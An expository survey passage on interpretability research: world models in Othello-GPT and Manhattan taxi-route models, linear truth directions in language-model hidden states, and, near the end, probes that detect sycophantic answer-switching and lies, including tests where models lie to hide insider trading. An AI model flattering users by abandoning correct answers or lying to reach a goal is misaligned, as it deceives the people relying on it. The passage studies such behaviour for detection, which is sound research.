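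These interventions also meet Harding's condition about error. The edited state stands for a board that differs from the real one, and the model then gives high ranks to moves that are legal on the false board and may be illegal on the real one. This error is more specific than the general loss of accuracy that almost any damage to a network would cause. The predicted moves closely fit a board with just one altered square, so the edit probably did not disturb many other squares. As with the steered states discussed earlier, it may be that no move list produces the edited states, but the unedited states already match the real board and the model's predictions.

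### The same game with seven other models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. For models trained on championship games, the two-move error rates were between 21.9% and 37.2%. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models worse at Othello.

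The team also compared different models by looking for a linear map that would turn one model's final hidden states into another's. After mapping, the average similarity between states ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the models, the games and whether the method could use matched pairs of positions. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence that language models learn the Othello board than the earlier probes provided.

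That claim goes too far, because two models can arrange their states alike by both tracking the board or by both tracking something simpler, such as how many moves players have made. The compared models were also trained on only 20,000 games, and 24% to 38% of their top moves on random games were still illegal, so states that matched well across models did not yet support reliable play. The re-test shows that many kinds of language model can learn legal play from move lists, but the interventions on Othello-GPT remain better evidence that a model uses an internal board.

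### One board or many rules of thumb?

The title of an online post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, states a common objection to these results. The model may have no general procedure for updating a board, only many rules that each cover a few squares.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules in individual neurons, the small units inside a layer. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict how active the neuron would be. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They quote an example from earlier work of a neuron that responds if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

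The team then switched off the neurons whose rules made a particular square legal along one line, such as a diagonal. Outside the middle of the board, this cut the square's probability to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where the square was legal along that line, compared with 0.76% of cases where it was legal along a different line. So the neurons do roughly what their rules describe, but in most cases the model still gave the move a substantial share of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms contribute, and cite work on one that carries changes of ownership from turn to turn without following rules of this kind.

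A model that uses many local rules may still represent the board. The rules of Othello are local, since a capture depends only on the discs along one line. In the example from A4, the rule takes part of the board as its input and updates other squares. The model could use a collection of such rules to work out the board. Nanda and colleagues point out that a model like this would need about 60 layers to update a board one move at a time over a full game, and Othello-GPT has eight. It has to combine evidence from many moves at once. A commenter on the online post suggests that a collection of rules may be close to the best that its architecture allows.

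A more serious difficulty is that the model sometimes finds the legal moves without the full board. Nanda and colleagues found cases, from about the middle of the game onward, in which an earlier layer had all the legal moves right while the probe still misread some squares. These cases became more common towards the end of the game, when almost any empty square may be a legal move and a simple rule is often enough. But editing the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as intended, with only 0.11 errors per position. The model therefore appears to use both the board and some shortcuts.

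If the rules together represent the board, the model should treat any two games that have reached the same position the same way. Researchers can test this without examining the model's neurons.

### When two histories lead to the same place

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, base such a test on automata theory. A *deterministic finite automaton* has a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input token. It rejects tokens that are illegal in its current state. Othello fits this description because each legal move turns one position into another.

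The Myhill–Nerode theorem provides the criterion. Two histories that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations. If they lead to different states and the automaton has no redundant states, some continuation must be legal after only one of them.

A simple street map might have four junctions at the corners of a square: NW, NE, SW and SE. Two-way streets connect NW to SW, SW to SE, and SE to NE. The northern side of the square has no street.

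| Current junction | Legal next turn | Legal pairs of turns |
|---|---|---|
| NW | South | South–north, south–east |
| NE | South | South–north, south–west |
| SW | North, east | North–south, east–north, east–west |
| SE | North, west | North–south, west–north, west–east |

One taxi starts at NW and drives south, then east. Another starts at NE and drives south. Both are now at SE, so a model with the right map must accept the same continuations after both routes. If it accepts "west, north" for one taxi but not the other, it treats the same place as two different places. Vafa and colleagues call this a *compression* error.

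A taxi at NW or NE can only go south, so testing the next turn can't show whether the model has confused the two junctions. Testing the continuation "south, east" can, because it is legal from NW but not from NE. If the model accepts it from both, it has made an error of *distinction*. "South, east" is the only two-turn continuation that is legal from NW but not from NE, so the model has found none of the continuations it should have, and its *recall* for that pair of junctions is zero.

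A model can predict next tokens very well and still have learned almost nothing about the state. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven contains no information about the board, but it suggests a legal move in more than 99% of states. They prove that a model would have the right automaton if its next-token predictions were exactly right after every history, but nearly right predictions don't guarantee this.

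### Taxis in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models of taxi routes. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and turned the start and end points of real taxi rides into routes. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained some models on shortest routes, others on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and others on random routes.

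Given new pairs of origins and destinations, the models produced valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. A probe on the last layer could usually identify the taxi's current intersection. The models did much worse on the consistency tests.

| Training routes | Top next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Histories with the same state treated alike | Recall for different states |
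|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The 100% figures for the next turn are rounded, and no model was perfect. Here the state includes the current intersection and the destination. A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. When Vafa and colleagues limited the test to a single turn, the model trained on random routes treated histories with the same state alike in every case. With longer continuations, it did so only half the time.

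The low recall of the models trained on shortest routes is weaker evidence of a faulty map than it seems. Their training routes contained no detours, so even a model with a perfect map may well give a legal detour a low probability. But a model with a perfect map should still produce the same routes after two histories that end at the same intersection with the same destination, so the scores of 10% and 5% are harder to reconcile with a perfect map. The scoring is strict, since a pair of histories fails if any one of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after one and not after the other. But a sample of 30 can also miss disagreements, so the true scores may be lower.

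To see what map a model's routes implied, the team wrote a program that reconstructed streets from 6,400 generated routes. The program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The map implied by the model trained on random routes included streets whose directions contradicted their labels, and others that would have needed flyovers to cross the streets below. When the team added random errors to correct routes at the model's own rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors alone don't explain the false streets.

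Detours showed the practical effects of a model's inconsistencies. At each turn, with a fixed probability, Vafa and colleagues replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that kept the destination reachable, and the model continued from there. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The model trained on random routes did much better, with 97% of its routes valid even at a 50% chance, although it had failed half the tests on histories with the same state. A model can therefore be inconsistent in ways that rarely matter for a particular task.

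### The same test on Othello and on seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also tested both versions of Othello-GPT. When two move histories led to the same position, the version trained on random games treated them alike 98% of the time, and its recall in distinguishing different positions was 100%. When the team replaced up to half of its moves with other legal ones, at least 96% of its games remained legal. The version trained on championship games almost never treated histories that led to the same position alike. When each of its moves had a 10% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, only 5% of its games remained legal.

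This weakens the rules-of-thumb objection for the version trained on random games, the same one Nanda and colleagues probed. If its rules covered only fragments of the game, different move sequences leading to the same position should often have produced different predictions. Instead, the model behaves almost exactly as though it kept track of a single board.

The objection has more force against the championship version, though that model's score on histories with the same position may have an explanation that doesn't count against it. The model predicts what strong players will do, and how they reached a position may help predict how they will continue, so two games with the same board could justify slightly different predictions. The many illegal moves it predicts after unexpected ones are harder to explain away.

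In a third test, Vafa and colleagues gave eight chat models puzzles in ordinary language about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seatings that the statements so far leave open, like the set W in the example of the French capital. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves open the same single seating as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so the same further statements should be acceptable after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the seating, but it treated only 21% of such pairs alike. The highest score was 53%, from Qwen 1.5 (110B). These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a model can solve a puzzle and still handle equivalent descriptions differently.

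### What the model carries over to a new task

A model can distinguish two positions for one purpose and treat them as the same for another. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a follow-up to the taxi study, examines a model's *inductive bias*, meaning how it extends a small amount of new information to other cases. If a model organises its learning around Othello boards, what it learns about one board should extend to other move histories that lead to that board. The models in the study tended instead to extend what they learned to histories with the same legal next moves, even when the boards differed.

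Suppose two Othello positions have different discs but the same legal moves. A model that generalizes mainly by which moves are legal will tend to apply a new fact about one position to the other, even when the fact depends on the discs. The two positions may still allow different games later on, so a model that predicts whole games correctly must distinguish them internally, though it may make little use of the difference when it learns something new.

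Harding's account allows for this because it judges representation relative to a task. Othello-GPT can represent the board for predicting legal moves without representing it for every other task. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying the conditions to a task makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful in explanations. The result on inductive bias suggests that the less general claim is sometimes the correct one. Saying that the model "has a board" would suggest that it also uses the board in new tasks, and it often may not.

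### What a probe, an intervention and a consistency test establish

A successful probe shows that hidden states carry information, but not that the model has a coherent map. A probe could recover the current intersection from the taxi models' hidden states at least 91% of the time, yet the models' routes implied impossible streets. An intervention shows that later layers respond to a particular change as they would if they used a representation of the board, at least in the positions tested. The model may still also have shortcuts that bypass the board.

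A consistency test shows whether a model's outputs fit a single set of states across many histories. It examines only outputs, so it can't show where the model stores the state or whether the state exists as a separate component. A large enough lookup table of legal continuations would pass. A failure is also ambiguous, because when two taxis reach the same intersection, the model might place one of them wrongly, or it might place both correctly and then choose turns badly.

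Researchers can separate these explanations by probing the hidden states after both histories and, if one state gives the wrong intersection, correcting it as Harding proposes. If the two sets of continuations then match, the model had misrepresented the taxi's location. If they still differ, the fault is in how later layers use the location, or in something else the probe did not measure.

These experiments don't settle whether Othello-GPT's states are about a physical board, and Harding deliberately sets that question aside. On the function-based theory discussed earlier, training to predict moves in a closed game might be enough to make them about one. But the experiments work equally well if "board" means only the abstract structure defined by the rules, since the model has never encountered any other kind.

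## True and false sentences about cities: looking for truth in hidden states

"The city of Lyon is in France" is true, and "The city of Lyon is in Spain" is false. A language model almost surely has different hidden states after these two sentences, as it would after any two different sentences. It would be more informative to find that the states after true sentences share something that the states after false ones lack, whatever the sentences are about. Researchers usually look for a *truth direction*, a direction in state space along which the hidden states of true and false sentences separate.

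In most of these experiments, the model reads a sentence someone else wrote, so the results are about how it processes statements and only indirectly about what it prints. "Admissible" here describes hidden states. Probes use states the model can reach, but interventions may use states it can't.

### A classifier trained on labelled sentences

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an early truth probe in their 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They ran language models on true and false statements about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each statement. They trained a small neural network to classify the statements as true or false from these states.

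*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how Azaria and Mitchell tested whether a model's hidden states differ between true and false statements. They used two models with 32 layers each, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and trained a separate classifier on each of five layers. Each classifier was trained on statements about five topics and then had to sort statements about a sixth into true and false, so it couldn't succeed just by learning which cities are in which countries. The classifiers did well on the new topics, which suggested that true statements have something in common inside the model.

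The training sentences were nearly all affirmative, and people had to label every one. A classifier trained this way learns to predict the labels, so if people label a false sentence true because they believe it, the classifier does best by learning what they believe.

### Searching without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use logic instead of labels. The answer to a clear yes-or-no question can't be both yes and no, so they looked for a property of hidden states that is consistent with this.

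For the question "Is Lyon in France?", their method writes one text, x+, that ends in "Yes" and another, x−, that ends in "No". The most obvious difference between the two hidden states is the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. A probe then turns each state into a number p between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all questions, of

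(p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every sentence.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | Left-hand term | Right-hand term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
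| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A probe can always reduce its loss by moving from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.99 and 0.01, so its outputs don't measure how confident the model is. The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers. The method therefore sorts texts into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labelling the groups and kept the better score, so no probe could score below 50%.

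They tested the method on ten sets of questions, most of them about longer texts such as film reviews. Averaged over five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, slightly more often than the models' own answers (67.2%) but less often than a probe trained on labels (83.7%). The gap between probe and model was larger in a test where the prompt began with questions that had wrong answers. The accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The hidden states still held the information the model needed to answer correctly.

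### From one topic to another, and from reading to changing

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler sentences than Burns and colleagues. One set has the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", and another contains the same sentences with "not" added. Other sets are about the English translations of Spanish words or which of two numbers is larger. They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

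Marks and Tegmark first looked for the hidden states that affect the model's answer. They gave the model two labelled examples, then asked it to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from a run in which the city was Toronto. Replacing states at the city's name made "TRUE" more likely, as one would expect, and so did replacing states at the end of the sentence, including the full stop. The model seems to gather information about the whole sentence in these final states, so they trained their probes on them.

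Their preferred direction is the average state after true sentences minus the average state after false ones. *Logistic regression*, a standard way to fit a weighted sum to labels, can give a different direction. Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, truth adds (1, 0), falsehood adds (−1, 0), and an unrelated feature adds either (2, 2) or (−2, −2). The true states are then (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the false ones are (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the direction in which truth moves the states. Logistic regression instead gives the direction (1, −1), which ignores the unrelated feature and yields 1 for both true states and −1 for both false ones. This direction classifies the states better, but adding (1, −1) to a state also changes its second number, which truth does not affect.

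The probes often worked on new kinds of sentence. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on the Spanish translations, so they must have learned more than facts about numbers.

A truth probe might still have learned which sentences are *probable*, since the sentences people write are often true. Marks and Tegmark found that probability and truth have a correlation of −0.63 for negated sentences about cities, because the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. They also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did worse than chance on sentences where the probable version is false, so the truth probes were using something besides probability.

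Marks and Tegmark then added the truth direction to the hidden states after false Spanish translations, or subtracted it after true ones, and measured how far this shifted the model's labels. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" averages 0.6 for true sentences and −0.4 for false ones, a gap of 1. If adding the direction raises the average for false sentences to 0.45, it has closed 0.85 of the gap, so the score is 0.85. A score of 1 means the model labels false sentences as true as confidently as it does true ones.

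| Sentences that supplied the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
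| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction found with sentences about cities can therefore change how the model labels Spanish translations, which is good evidence that the two topics share a feature the model uses. The last row weakens this evidence, because a direction that separates likely from unlikely text also shifted the labels a lot, even though it predicts truth poorly. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish translations, so changing either one may have much the same effect. Repeating the intervention on negated sentences would better separate the effects of truth and probability.

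The prompt also asked the model to label the sentence, so the experiment shows that the model can use the feature when asked about truth, but not that it does so when simply continuing a text.

### Other properties that flip

Burns and colleagues assume that few properties other than truth satisfy their method's loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy that loss perfectly.

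A probe can reach zero loss by tracking whether a question mentions a city whose name begins with L. For "Is Lyon in Spain?", it outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text. For "Is Seville in Spain?", it outputs 0 for "Yes" and 1 for "No". Both answers are wrong, but each pair of outputs adds up to 1 and contains a zero, so the loss is zero. In general, let h be 1 for questions with a given property and 0 for the rest. If p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h, the left-hand term is (h − h)² and the right-hand term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h. Both are always zero, because the loss requires only that the probe's output flip when the answer flips.

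The theorem leaves open whether a probe that takes a weighted sum of the hidden state can produce such outputs. The probe would have to respond to "L" with "Yes" and to other letters with "No". A similar combination kept simple probes of Othello-GPT from reading black and white discs. The probe can do this only if the model's states already encode the combination.

Experiments suggest that methods for finding truth without labels often find some other feature instead. Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews that a model called Chinchilla had to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The methods' accuracy fell to 50%. Many of the probes identified the added word perfectly, depending on the random numbers they started from.

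In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone agreed with, and gave her opinion of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the content of the review. A chat-style model showed the effect as clearly only when Alice emphatically repeated her opinion. Because the text continues "I think it is", the probes may have correctly predicted the answer of a speaker who always agrees with Alice. But that is still what a character in the text would say, and nothing in the loss distinguishes it from what the model has learned about the review.

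According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and the method then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge. This holds for some prompts, which would explain the good results of Burns and colleagues, but somebody has to check each time, which requires labels.

### Sentences with "not"

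Labelled probes can fail too, as Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30b, and it did well on affirmative sentences. They then tested it on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would have scored around 50%. Five of the six probes scored lower than that, which means they tended to get negated sentences backwards.

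Levinstein and Herrmann then added training data. They trained new probes on all the affirmative sentences, including the affirmative versions of the test sentences, and on 550 negated sentences about companies. These probes still did poorly on negated scientific facts.

They also tested the unlabelled method on sentences paired with their negations. Probes that computed a weighted sum reached losses between 0.002 and 0.004, close to the minimum, but were only 53% to 56% accurate. The scoring makes 50% the lowest possible accuracy, so these probes barely distinguished true sentences from false ones. This is expected from the theorem of Farquhar and colleagues, since a probe can satisfy the loss with a property unrelated to truth.

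Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that labelled data can never rule out every alternative to truth. Researchers can label only sentences whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are also widely believed and found in textbooks. Marks and Tegmark accept that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using their simple sentences. If a probe passed every such test, we would still need a standard for belief, discussed in a later section, to decide whether it had found one.

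### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why the probes get negated sentences backwards. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p, the sentence's *polarity*, be 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. Their model of the hidden state starts from the average for sentences of that topic and polarity, and adds the shift

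t·g + t·p·q,

where g and q are two directions in state space. The g part always points the same way for true sentences. The q part points one way for true affirmative sentences and the opposite way for true negated ones.

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't tell g from q, because p is always 1 and the shift is t·(g + q). It therefore learns the direction g + q. Assume for simplicity that g and q are at right angles, so that g · q = 0. The probe then reads

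(t·g + t·p·q) · (g + q) = t(|g|² + p|q|²).

If g has length 1 and q has length 2, the readings are as follows.

| Sentence | t | p | Reading along g + q | Reading along g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Lyon is in Spain | −1 | 1 | −5 | −1 |
| Lyon is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| Lyon is not in France | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

The probe classifies every affirmative sentence correctly and gets both negated ones wrong. The errors depend on the lengths of the two vectors. If g had length 2 and the other vector had length 1, the probe would give a true negated sentence a score of 3 and would still work. If the lengths were equal, it would give every negated sentence a score of 0 and couldn't tell the true ones from the false ones.

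Training on both kinds of sentence solves the problem. The average shift is then g for true sentences, halfway between g + q and g − q, and −g for false ones. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that adding negated sentences about cities made their probes more accurate on other negated sentences.

The product t·p is 1 for "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is not in France", and −1 for the two sentences about Spain. So q may mark only whether the city and the country belong together, whatever the rest of the sentence says. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested that a model might represent such a "close association" separately from truth. Direction g is harder to explain as something other than truth, because a model can't group "Lyon is not in Spain" with the true sentences unless it combines what it has learned about Lyon with the word "not".

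Bürger and colleagues fitted the directions g and q to states from LLaMA3-8B and measured how well each separated true sentences from false ones. Their measure, *AUROC*, is the chance that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every false sentence scores higher than every true one. The AUROC for g was 0.98 on affirmative and negated sentences together. For q, it was close to 1 on affirmative sentences and close to 0 on negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 families.

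A much smaller model shows the same reversal. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a direction to affirmative sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. A direction fitted to both kinds scored 0.954 on negated sentences.

Direction g also separated true from false sentences of kinds that weren't in its training data, including German translations and sentences that joined two claims with "and" or "or". But the repair worked mostly because the training data included negated sentences. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mix of sentences was 94.6% accurate on new topics, compared with 93.9% for the classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on g, though their classifier did better on sentences with "and" or "or".

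Besides the two directions, the hidden states apparently contain features that correlate with truth only within one topic. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the states, a new probe could still separate true from false sentences about cities, but it failed on other topics.

A direction can also separate true from false sentences perfectly without providing a usable test of truth. Sentences about cities had an AUROC of 1.0 along g, but the classifier got about 200 of them wrong with a threshold learned from other topics. Nearly all of these errors were false sentences classified as true. They occurred because the correct threshold along g differed between topics.

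Bürger and colleagues didn't intervene along g and q, so their results show only that the hidden states contain the information. They also tested their classifier on lies that a model told in role-play. That test bears on whether there is one representation of truth or several, which is the subject of the next section.

### Why a truth direction would form

A model can learn that "France" often follows "Lyon is in" without marking any sentence as true or false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that a truth direction helps because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. After a false claim about the moon landing, for example, a claim that the Earth is flat becomes more likely, so a model can predict the rest of a text better if it tracks whether the text has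 been accurate so far.

The evidence from real text comes from a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked each event as certainly true, certainly false or neither. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were marked false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be marked false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article that accurately denied two rumours would count as containing two falsehoods.

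To study the effect by itself, Ravfogel and colleagues invented a language in which every text consists of two pairs, such as "Lyon France Seville Spain". With probability ρ, both pairs are correct. Otherwise, the second item in each pair is random. A model that has learned the correct pairs still doesn't know whether to predict "Spain" after "Seville", unless it checks whether the text's first pair was correct. With many possible answers, the check saves

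H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits of prediction error per text. If half of the texts are true, that is one full bit. If 99% are true, it is only about 0.08 bits, so the reward for representing truth is much smaller.

They then worked out how a single-layer model could do the checking. Suppose each country is paired with just one city. In a simplified version of their solution, reading "Lyon" adds a component for the expected answer, France, and subtracts one for Lyon. Reading "France" adds a component for Lyon and subtracts one for France. After "Lyon France", all the components cancel. After "Lyon Spain", four remain, for Lyon, France, Seville and Spain. If each has length 1 and they are all at right angles to one another, their sum has length 2.

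The model then divides the whole hidden state by its length, a standard step called *normalisation*. Suppose every state also contains the same additional component, of length 1. After a true pair, the state consists only of this component, which keeps its length of 1. After a false pair, the total length is √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, so the component shrinks to about 0.45. A probe that reads this component can therefore tell true pairs from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in their solution, no weighted sum could do so before normalisation. Normalisation also makes the model's prediction of the next answer more confident after a true pair than after a false one.

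One-layer models trained on texts of which 99% were true learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches of training texts, the models had memorised the correct pairs, and they predicted the correct answer even after a false pair. A truth direction appeared abruptly only after about 7,500 batches, or around a million texts. At roughly the same time, the models began to lower the probability of the correct answer after a false pair. When all the training texts were true, no truth direction formed in these models, although the theory for the simplified version predicted one. Small models trained on English sentences paired in the same way went through the same two phases.

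It is less certain that large models use this mechanism, and Ravfogel and colleagues present it as only one way a truth direction could arise. They tested two of its predictions on Llama-3-8B, using sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a truth direction to the hidden states at one layer tended to make the correct answer more probable again. The model was completing an ordinary sentence, not labeling one as true or false, so this result fills part of the gap that Marks and Tegmark's interventions left. But the added vector was three times the difference between the average true and false states, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model processes unaltered text.

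In the invented language, the "true" answer is the one that most often follows a name in the training texts. If nearly everyone wrote that Lyon was in Spain, a model trained on their texts would place that sentence on the true side. The mechanism explains how a model could represent agreement with most of what it has read. Such agreement matches the truth when most of the relevant text is accurate.

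### Facts that the model doesn't know

A model's training data may also contain too little about a fact for the model to separate true sentences about it from false ones. Vicidomini, an independent researcher, argues that a single direction captures less of the difference between true and false sentences when the model hasn't learned the facts. The July 2026 study covers 14 small models, with about half a billion to three billion parameters.

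Vicidomini used pairs of affirmative sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and found the main direction in which the hidden states of each pair differ. The hidden states were taken at the full stop. This matters because without the full stop, the last token is "star" or "planet", and a direction can separate the sentences partly by identifying the word. Vicidomini compared this direction with a probe that could use the whole hidden state. The AUROC figures below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

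| Sentences | Single direction | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, a set of often obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA, mixed | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model knew the common facts but could complete only 32% of a sample from CounterFact correctly. Both the single direction and the full probe were much worse at separating true sentences from false ones when the model knew less. The claim about dimensions depends on the gap between the two, which grew by only 0.011 from the common facts to the obscure ones. One of the sets had 45 pairs, so a difference this small could easily be chance. The gap in the last row is much larger because that row mixes two kinds of material. Vicidomini attributes this to truth having somewhat different directions for different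 kinds of fact.

Vicidomini also reports that within each family of models, the gap shrinks as the share known rises. The two Llama-3.2 models fit this pattern, with gaps of 0.141 at 36% known and 0.118 at 42%, but some others in the study don't. In the Granite family, the model with the higher share known had a slightly larger gap. The chat version of Gemma-2 had a slightly lower share known than the original but a far smaller gap, 0.007 against 0.098. The gap also doesn't show whether a full probe gains its advantage from one further direction or from hundreds.

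The better-supported finding is that truth becomes harder to read from hidden states when the model hasn't learned the facts. If a probe can't separate true from false sentences about obscure towns, the probe may be bad, or the model may lack the information. Vicidomini helps distinguish these explanations by asking the model to complete the same facts before examining its hidden states.

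## An answer changed to please the user: one representation of truth or several?

Suppose a language model correctly answers (A) to a mathematics question. In a new conversation, a user asks the same question, mentions having a PhD in mathematics and says the answer is (D), and the model answers (D). Researchers call this *sycophancy*. A probe trained on sentences about cities might show whether the model's hidden states represent (D) as false, but only if the model represents falsehood in the same way for cities and for mathematics.

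"Admissible" again describes hidden states that prompts can produce.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well truth probes trained on one kind of truth work on another, mainly in the chat model Llama-3.3-70B. They had another model write true claims of four kinds and false versions of them, then removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand, leaving about 1,200 claims of each kind. For ethical truth, they took 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing collection and added a verdict to each.

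| Kind of truth | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

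For the sycophancy set, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about science, mathematics and medicine and treated its answers as its "true beliefs". They then repeated each question with an invented biography that presented the user as an expert, such as a physics professor at Stanford, who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with an honest case that had the same question and biography, except that the user preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement. Llama-3.3-70B switched in 8.5% of cases, and less often when its original answer was correct or when it had been confident.

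The other set of lies uses true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell. Each statement comes after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user therefore expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues labelled the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest. They call this set *expectation-inverted*.

They averaged the hidden states over the words of each answer at one middle layer, and fitted probes by logistic regression.

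| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | New examples from the same set | Above 0.95 |
| Ordinary truths | Either set of lies | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | Ordinary truths | About 0.28 |
| All sets together | Each set | About as good as the best single-set probe |

Probes trained on any one of the five ordinary kinds of truth worked well on the other four. They also detected most of the lies in older tests, in which lying helps a model achieve a goal, such as hiding insider trading.

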